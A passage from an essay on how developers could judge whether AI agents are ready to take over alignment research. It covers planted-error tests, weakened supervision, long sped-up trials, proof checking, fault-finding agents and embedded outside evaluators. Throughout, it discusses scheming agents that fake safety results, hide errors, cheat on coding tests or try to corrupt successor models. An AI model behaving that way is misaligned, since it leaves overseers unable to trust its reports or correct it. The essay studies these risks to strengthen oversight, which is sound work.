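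With only 40 planted faults, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 45% to 74%, so the total number of genuine faults could plausibly be from 12 to 20. Allowing for chance in how many of them the reviewers found would widen that range.

The overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Planted faults found | Detection rate | Genuine faults found | Estimated genuine total |
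|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | 20 | 18 | 90% | 6 | 6.7 |
| Mistaken interpretations | 20 | 6 | 30% | 3 | 10 |

The estimated total is now about 17, and about seven of the eight missed faults are mistaken interpretations. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would underestimate how common mistaken interpretations are, and they are the more dangerous kind of fault.

The method assumes that planted faults are as hard to notice as genuine ones. This is doubtful, because whoever plants a fault has to think of it first, and research agents may make mistakes that no person would. The measured value of d is therefore probably too high. Bowkis and colleagues also note that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an AI reviewer might flag a planted fault because it notices the change of author, without understanding the error. One remedy is to take agents'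 genuine mistakes that were discovered later and show them to reviewers who haven't heard about them.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on how to tell whether automated alignment will fail, proposes a similar test for the whole field. Safety researchers would receive faulty research, or a faulty model, without being told what was wrong with it. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we would have little reason to expect them to catch complex ones, even from an agent that wasn't trying to deceive them. Its author now thinks the experiment mostly wouldn't work as designed, but a similar one might. In the closest existing study, several teams examined a model that others had tampered with. That study tested interpretability methods, which look inside a model, rather than researchers' general ability to judge AI-written work.

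A bad result in such a test would be more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss simple planted errors, the developer knows it can't rely on them, but even if they catch every one, they may still miss errors that nobody knew how to plant.

### Fields where experts can judge the answer

Greenblatt suggests using fields such as string theory, where people have spent decades working out which ideas are fruitful, as stand-ins for alignment. Developers would start an agent from an early state of the field, let it work by itself for a long time, and have experts judge whether its progress was reasonable. He expects this to allow the most thorough tests of research ability, though they could take a lot of work to set up.

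The method shortens the time people need to understand the agent's work, because the experts have already thought through the alternatives. It assumes that an agent's ability and honesty carry over from one field to another. Greenblatt himself doubts that success in string theory would show much about whether an agent makes good strategic decisions. If strategic decision-making were the only ability left to test, he says, people could keep making those decisions for a while and let agents do the rest.

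Expert judgement also takes effort to collect, but a score without it can mislead. In 2026, the best models appeared to get at least half the questions wrong on leading physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists regraded such tests. They found that the tests were faulty and that the models were close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks. If established physics benchmarks can be this unreliable, a quickly assembled test of alignment research deserves at least as much suspicion.

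Forecasting could be a proxy for judgement. Greenblatt imagines an agent that has never trained on forecasting but is given a huge budget to forecast as well as it can. To succeed, it might have to train a copy of itself for the task, notice where the copy's training data differed from the real questions, and decide how much to trust each source. The forecasts would be easy to score, even though the decisions behind them would be hard to check. The test would be much less useful if developers trained agents to pass it, because the agents might learn to forecast without learning to manage a difficult problem.

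### Weaker supervision on purpose

People can't directly measure how an agent behaves on tasks that nobody can check. But they can make a smaller version of the problem by supervising an agent less well than they could. They train it with hurried or unskilled reviewers, give it harder tasks, and then use their best reviewers to see what went wrong.

Suppose reviewers train an agent only on tasks they can check in an hour. The developer then pays experts to examine its work on harder tasks and gets these invented results:

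| Time needed to check a task | Serious faults |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 10 hours | 3% |
| 100 hours | 4.5% |

Each tenfold increase in checking time multiplies the fault rate by 1.5. If that trend continued, the rate would be about 6.8% on tasks that take 1,000 hours to check. The developer could make this estimate without doing the 1,000 hours of checking.

Greenblatt would like a chart of this kind that covers task difficulty and length as well as the quality of supervision during training. He expects the real results to be much messier. The most reassuring result would be that better supervision hardly changed the agent's behaviour, because then the limits of human supervision might not matter much.

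Developers can test their selection process in the same way. They could use quick reviews to choose the best of several training methods, then evaluate that method with thorough reviews. If the method does much worse than expected, the quick reviews were rewarding work that only looked good.

The method relies on extrapolation, which fails if behaviour changes suddenly beyond the range of the tests. The sharp rise in cheating on impossible coding tasks is a reason to take this risk seriously. The method also needs reviewers who can get the right answer by spending more time. Greenblatt points out that extra effort may not produce a highly accurate answer in philosophy and other conceptual work. The reviewers could then all share a mistake, and the chart would show an agent learning to agree with them.

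### A long trial at high speed

Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for months, as errors accumulate or its aims drift. If AI systems work much faster than people, a developer can fit a long project into a short trial. In the one-month trial that Greenblatt describes, each agent would work at 50 times human speed and so do about four years of work.

The trial needs to predict behaviour over a period only five times as long, and Greenblatt doesn't consider this the main difficulty. But that is still a large extrapolation if the trial is the only evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an agent with no earlier record that passed a one-month trial without a failure would have only a 1/(1 + 5) chance, or about 17%, of getting through the next five months without one. Ten independent one-month trials without a failure would raise that chance to 10/(10 + 5), or about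 67%.

The improvement from running trials in parallel depends on failures being equally likely at any time. If a fault appears only in the third month, ten one-month trials will all miss it. Trials with copies of the same agent are also not fully independent.

Speeding up the trial helps reveal faults that depend on how much an agent has thought or done, but not those that depend on outside events. The trial also can't include the riskiest parts of the real job, such as training a more powerful successor, unless earlier tests have shown that this would be reasonably safe. A real handover might involve up to hundreds of thousands of agents, more than a developer would want to commit to a test.

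People would still have to judge the results, which could take much longer than the trial. The developer would do better to choose projects whose results experts can check quickly, although this makes the trial less like the work it is meant to represent.

### Computer-checked proofs

When research takes the form of a mathematical proof, a computer can save most of the time people would spend checking it. In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by explicit rules, and a program such as Lean verifies each one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes how much less time these proofs now take to produce. People needed about 20 working years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing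 13 million lines.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone could state this in Lean using its natural numbers without noticing that they include zero, which would make the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that was true but not the one intended.

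In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proves only one of the paper's lesser results. A reader who knew only that each paper came with checked code could easily assume, wrongly, that every main theorem had been checked.

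The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows how computers and experts divide the work. Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and in October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that a quantum version of it exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the result. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 3 November the committee was checking that the definitions in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, matched the standard ones.

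The experts finished by 25 November, after about a month on questions that no proof checker could answer. Douglas and colleagues say the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced, since a computer had already settled whether the proof was valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

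They could write those tests because physicists already have a precise idea of what Yang–Mills theory is. Alignment researchers have no comparably precise definition of a model that isn't scheming. They could prove narrower claims, such as that a monitoring system will catch a certain kind of attack under stated assumptions, but judging whether those assumptions hold for a real model would still be a fuzzy task. A proof checker can also list every assumption a theorem uses, so reviewers could see immediately if ten formal results relied on the same doubtful one.

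### AI labour spent on finding faults

More research usually means more work for reviewers. But agents can also look for faults in existing work, and a fault that anyone can reproduce takes little time to confirm. In cryptography, for example, designers publish their systems so that others can try to break them.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a serious weakness in about 60 hours for about $100,000. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, and the agents were the first to find such a symmetry in HAWK. The expected number of operations needed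 to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK the next day. The result was relatively easy to confirm because the attack ran from start to finish on a computer.

Another result from the same project took much longer to confirm. Mythos needed a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Nobody can run this attack, because even the improved version requires far too much computation. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A fault-finding agent therefore saves time only when it can demonstrate the fault, because otherwise reviewers have another argument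 to check.

A failure to find faults is also weak evidence that there are none. Mythos initially answered that the known attacks against AES could not be improved, and it found an improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. In the work on HAWK, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked. In both cases, a developer who accepted the first answer would have received a report of no faults.

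Unlike most of the work of building a record, finding faults benefits from many parallel attempts, because only one has to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of finding a certain fault, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts will find it. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent, and if none of the copies can recognise the fault, more attempts won't help. The developer can test for this by planting faults and seeing which ones the agents miss.

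In alignment research, an agent could try to break the method for reducing deception by searching for conversations in which the trained model still lies. Anyone could confirm a success by running the conversation again. An agent could also argue that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. That discovery might be more important, but checking it would be like checking the AES result without mathematics to settle the question.

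#### Replication by people who expect it to fail

In adversarial replication, another team tries to show that a result is wrong, instead of only checking whether they get the same result, as in ordinary replication. They might change the model, the data or the assumptions. This can expose errors that would otherwise surface only when later research failed, and several teams can work at once.

Alignment researchers seem to do little independent checking of each other's claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie was the only assessor and the sample was small, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still only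 28%. Navaie proposes that researchers treat every safety claim as false until it has survived this kind of challenge.

AI agents could make such challenges routine, since they are already good at rerunning experiments and repairing code. Copies of the agent that did the original research would mainly catch careless errors and lucky scores. To test the research's assumptions, a developer would need teams with different models and methods, and preferably a reason to want the result to fail. Even then, the teams might all accept the same benchmark as a fair measure of alignment.

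### Comparing the methods

Several of these methods work better together. For example, researchers can plant errors to check whether fault-finding agents are any good, and a long trial is easier to judge in a field that experts already understand. None of these methods can reveal a fault that appears only after more time in the outside world than the test allows.

| Method | Delay it reduces | What it assumes | Where it fails |
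|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test | Waiting for outcomes | The answer has not leaked into the training data | Experts still dispute the answer, or the agent knows too little to do modern research |
| Unpublished research | Waiting for outcomes | The answer is private and correct | Few such results exist, and each may be usable only once |
| Planted errors | Waiting for missed faults to surface | Planted faults are as hard to spot as genuine ones | Nobody thought of planting the kind of fault that matters |
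| Tests in other fields | Human understanding | Ability and honesty carry over to alignment | Alignment needs judgement that the other field doesn't test |
| Varied supervision | Checking the hardest tasks | Trends continue beyond the tasks people can check | Behaviour changes suddenly, or the best reviewers are wrong too |
| Long trial at high speed | Waiting for faults that build up as agents work | A shorter, smaller trial resembles the real job | Results take too long to judge, or faults depend on outside events |
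| Computer-checked proof | Checking each step | The formal theorem matches the real claim | Nobody can define the safety property precisely |
| AI fault-finding | Searching for faults | Agents can recognise the fault and demonstrate it | Agents share a blind spot, or people can't easily check their objections |
| Adversarial replication | Waiting for later research to expose errors | Teams differ in their models, methods and assumptions | Every team accepts the same mistaken measure |

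## How long a record to require before handing over research

While a developer collects a longer record, a less careful developer may build something dangerous. How much evidence to require before a handover therefore depends partly on the risk of waiting for it.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose handing over research today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and six more months of checking would cut that to 6%. If other developers add 0.5 percentage points of risk each month, waiting brings the total to 9%, one point better than handing over now. If they add a full point each month, the total is 12%, two points worse. The two choices carry equal risk when other developers add about 0.67 points a month. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

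The developer could also wait less than six months. Checking tends to find the most common faults first, so the early months probably remove the most risk. The next table assumes this.

| Months of checking | Risk from the handover | Total, if others add 0.5 points a month | Total, if others add 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
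| 3 | 7.2% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The developer should keep checking as long as another month removes more risk than it adds. That means three months at the lower rate and one month at the higher rate. If developers agreed to slow down and the outside risk fell to 0.25 points a month, all six months of checking would be worthwhile, and the total risk would be 7.5%.

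Without such an agreement, every developer can make this calculation about its rivals. Two careful developers might each hand over research after a month because each sees the other as the outside danger, even if both would be safer if both waited.

The calculation also assumes that the checks can find whatever is wrong, so it doesn't apply to a schemer that never slips during routine work.

### When people would do no better

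In February 2025, Josh Clymer, who also proposed back-testing automated researchers, suggested comparing a handover with continued human oversight. Oversight has its own risks, because people can leak secrets, tamper with training data or get tired of false alarms. Clymer thinks a developer should hand over a task when the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they would replace. By trustworthy, Clymer means about as safe as they appear in tests.

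Clymer expects capability to be the easier condition to establish. Researchers would work with the agents for several months and find them consistently more competent and reliable than human staff, even in tests designed to make them fail.

For trustworthiness, he gives several arguments, one of which includes a rule for when to stop collecting evidence:

1. Under human supervision, agents research whether an AI system is ready to take over. They might do the equivalent of several years of human work.
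2. The developer logs everything the agents do. People read samples, ask whether the agents considered a particular objection, and look at the part of the log that deals with it.
3. A separate team inserts errors and sabotage to test whether this supervision would catch them.
4. The developer follows the agents' recommendation once more supervised research would be unlikely to change it.

The last step makes sense because more evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. But a conclusion can also stop changing because all the research shares a mistaken assumption. In the earlier example of ten papers that all relied on one theory, an eleventh paper of the same kind would hardly have changed the estimate, even if the theory was wrong. A stable conclusion is more convincing if researchers with different models and methods have tried to overturn it.

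Clymer's standard is also relative. If continued oversight carried a 30% risk of catastrophe and a handover carried 25%, the handover would pass, although stopping development might be safer than either. Clymer says he is not trying to assess the absolute level of risk.

Another objection is that a record of good behaviour may not show that agents are skilled. Clymer argues that if agents behave safely in tests that resemble the new task, it would be odd for their behaviour to change wildly when the task begins, unless they had been faking. A commenter replied that a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy might make terrible decisions without ever having faked kindness. Clymer answered that developers would have to establish the agents' skill separately. That is feasible for running experiments, but much harder for overall safety assessments, because developers make so few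 of them.

Clymer also warns that a handover can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, about 20 years of work for one person. Someone may still have to approve each deployment, but they could not tell whether the agents were faking safety results. A developer that wants to require a certain track record therefore has to do so before agents are doing this much work.

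### When the graders cannot tell good arguments from bad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could produce an AI that can. He described a hypothetical set in 2020, in which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wants an AI to say honestly whether Open Philanthropy's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 is groundless. The organisation can train the AI only on its own writing. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than they thought.

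If Yudkowsky is right, a longer record doesn't help. The same judges grade all of it, so even a thousand prize-winning essays would show only that the AI had learned what those judges like.

Clymer replied that developers should train agents to imitate how good researchers improve their views, instead of to repeat the researchers' current opinions. In his example, an AI that imitates three months of a top researcher's work helps build one that imitates six months, which helps build one that imitates twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step is small, so Clymer thinks the main danger is that an agent fakes good behaviour along the way.

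Other commenters doubted that the steps would together be enough. One pointed out that several three-month efforts can't always replace a six-month one, because some thinking has to happen in order. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably inefficient and said he had described it to make the disagreement concrete. He expected agents to learn mainly from tasks with checkable answers, then train on some that are hard to check. The same commenter replied that this relies on good performance carrying over from checkable tasks to hard-to-check ones, which Yudkowsky had questioned.

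Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to records of human approval. It is weaker for resolved predictions, because events can prove the judges wrong. In his example, the arrival of human-level AI would eventually settle the question, but too late to be useful. Nobody in the exchange explained how a longer record would help for conceptual research that no event will settle.

#### What to do after catching a schemer

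The same discussion raised the question of what happens to a record when a test catches an agent scheming. One commenter argued that training the agent to stop would probably make it better at hiding its scheming. Another suggested discarding the model, training a new one by a different method and using the test only to check the result. This puts less pressure on models to beat the test, but it still selects for models that pass.

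A developer that does this has to remember how many models it discarded. The earlier test catches 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. If 10% of the developer's models are schemers, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being a schemer. If 90% are schemers, about seven in ten models fail, and one that passes still has a 65% chance of being a schemer. Someone who saw only the final model's clean result could not tell these situations apart.

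### Handing over in a rush

Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 essay for Redwood Research deals mainly with developers who are short of time. He thinks a rushed handover would be extremely risky and that more time for safety work would be highly preferable. But if a developer can't get more time, he thinks its best option is probably to hand over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy.

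He chooses weaker systems because they are less likely to scheme and easier for people to oversee and control. They would also be fast enough, perhaps working more than 30 times as fast as people. If the work needed a more capable system, the weaker systems could spend a long time investigating whether to build one.

Greenblatt gives a tentative estimate of how well this would go. With a good start, he thinks the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over other developers, such as one month. That month is time for the systems to work after the handover, not the length of the record people need before it. The estimate also has several conditions:

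- The systems are not scheming, which the essay mostly treats as a separate problem.
- They are aligned, capable and wise enough to make their successors better in all three respects.
- They can gain more time if they need it, for example by helping other developers to act more cautiously.

If there were a 70% chance of meeting these conditions, and the handover always failed when they weren't met, the overall chance of success would be about 63%. Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance that a handover goes well.

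He would use most of the available time before the handover and leave some for the AI systems afterwards. The developer should compare what another month of human preparation would achieve with what the systems could do with that month. The developer shouldn't wait long to rule out failures that would be obvious and harmless, because people and agents could work in parallel while finding out whether such failures occur.

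Greenblatt's approach may not require a minimum record. He says that if too little time is left, it could make sense to hand over research as a last resort, even to systems that are probably scheming. The amount of evidence required therefore depends on how bad the alternatives are, which a developer in a race has an incentive to exaggerate. Greenblatt worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to build more capable systems, and that some leaders would accept a high risk of AI takeover to build superintelligence first.

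He also thinks a rushed developer would struggle to collect good evidence, because testing depends on human judgement that AI can't easily speed up. He expects testing to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

Using a weaker system may also allow a longer track record, because the developer can keep the same agent instead of replacing it every two months. But a competitor may use a stronger agent.

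### Experiments first

Carlsmith plans to automate empirical research first, then use it to help automate conceptual research. His goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and the system could then help with the rest of the work.

Carlsmith points out that research can be automated without a handover. Agents could do all of it while people evaluated the results as they appeared and stepped in only when they found a problem. A developer could reasonably start this with a shorter record than a handover would need, because people could still correct mistakes.

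The agents would run large numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. They could test whether debates between AI systems help people judge an argument, whether dividing a problem into pieces makes it easier to check, and whether tools for inspecting a model's internals can detect deception. If some of these methods worked on questions with known answers, people could use them to start a track record for the agents' conceptual research.

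The methods may not be good enough. For example, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. He suggests experts might be in the same position with research beyond their level. He thinks the problem is substantially easier when the agents are only as good as top experts, which is a reason to begin before they become much more capable.

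Carlsmith hopes that companies automating other sciences will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But a developer could automate AI capabilities research first and reach much more dangerous systems before those problems are solved. He therefore considers it extremely important to slow down capabilities progress, and lists a lack of time as one way the plan could fail.

Carlsmith's plan would also give people more time to learn how to turn experiments into a safety assessment, the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but people might still not learn how to do it.

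### Extending trust one kind of task at a time

A developer doesn't have to trust an agent with everything at once. Greenblatt describes partial deference, in which people rely on AI systems for some tasks and keep control of others. A developer might accept an agent's conclusions in one area but still restrict what it can do on the company's computers.

The required record therefore depends on the task. The thresholds below are invented to show how a developer could use the earlier calculations.

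| Kind of task | Evidence needed before checking only a sample | Reasons to check everything again |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 300 clean outputs, from reviewers who catch 90% of planted coding errors | A fabricated result, or a lucky rerun presented as a finding |
| Interpreting experiments | 137 largely independent forecasts with no sign of overconfidence, and conclusions that survive challenges from a different model | Overconfident forecasts, or reviewers who start missing planted mistakes |
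| Choosing research directions | Good results on private research questions, and choices that experts still support a year later | Repeated failure to notice that an approach isn't working |
| Overall safety assessments | None yet: agents advise and people decide | Not applicable |

An agent can meet the first requirement within days, but the third takes at least a year. If the developer decides separately for each kind of task, it can use the agents where evidence comes quickly without treating that evidence as proof of their judgement on other kinds of task.

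#### Withdrawing trust

Checking only a sample saves work but delays the discovery of new problems. If reviewers check a share s of the outputs and catch a share d of the serious faults in them, the agent produces an average of 1/(sd) faulty outputs before reviewers find one, counting the one they find. If reviewers catch half of the serious faults in the outputs they check, that average is two when they check everything and 20 when they check a tenth.

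If an agent produces 100 outputs a week and 5% of them are faulty, it will have produced 20 faulty outputs after four weeks. Other research may depend on those outputs by then, so the developer needs a list of what to recheck. People must also remain able to take over the research again, which becomes harder if they no longer understand it.

Some failures, such as trying to hide an error, should count against an agent on every kind of task because they cast doubt on everything it has reported. But a coding error is weak evidence about how well the agent chooses research topics. A new model should have fewer permissions than its predecessor until it has done some of the same tasks under full checks. Meanwhile, the developer could keep using the older model for work it has a good record on.

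Greenblatt would have the AI systems keep reassessing the handover and bring people back in if that seemed better. This could catch honest mistakes that people would miss, but a scheming system would have no reason to report itself.

In a post on its alignment science blog, Anthropic describes how it would audit the alignment of early systems with human-level expertise in some important fields. It would run these audits at several points during training and use them as its main "bumpers" against unwittingly deploying a misaligned agent. Developers could require a model to pass such audits before it starts building a record, since a long run of good work from a model that failed them would prove little.

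### Who keeps the record

A developer that wants to hand over research has a reason to make the record look favourable. It could leave out failed runs, discarded models or forecasts that turned out wrong. An outside assessor with enough access could keep a full list of runs, models and forecasts and report any that the developer left out.

Assessors who test only a finished model may find problems too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company before its release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor.

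#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов adds that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

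In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

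Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) published its review of that argument in May, after the system card for Opus 4.7 had appeared. Because the argument covered only models up to Opus 4.6's capability, a more capable model would need a new argument, however long its predecessor's record was.

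SE Gyges, a writer on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The piece was published before the October announcement. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but an assessor that can't stop a handover can still make it harder to pass off a selective record as complete.

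#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the projects are directly relevant to a track record. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests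 capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This review could help establish d, the share of faults that the company's checks catch.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and expresses hope that it will be a step towards doing so.

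The pilots are also short compared with the time it takes to see the outcomes a record needs. To keep a record of predictions about the next 18 months, an assessor would need the right to store the predictions now and collect the results later.
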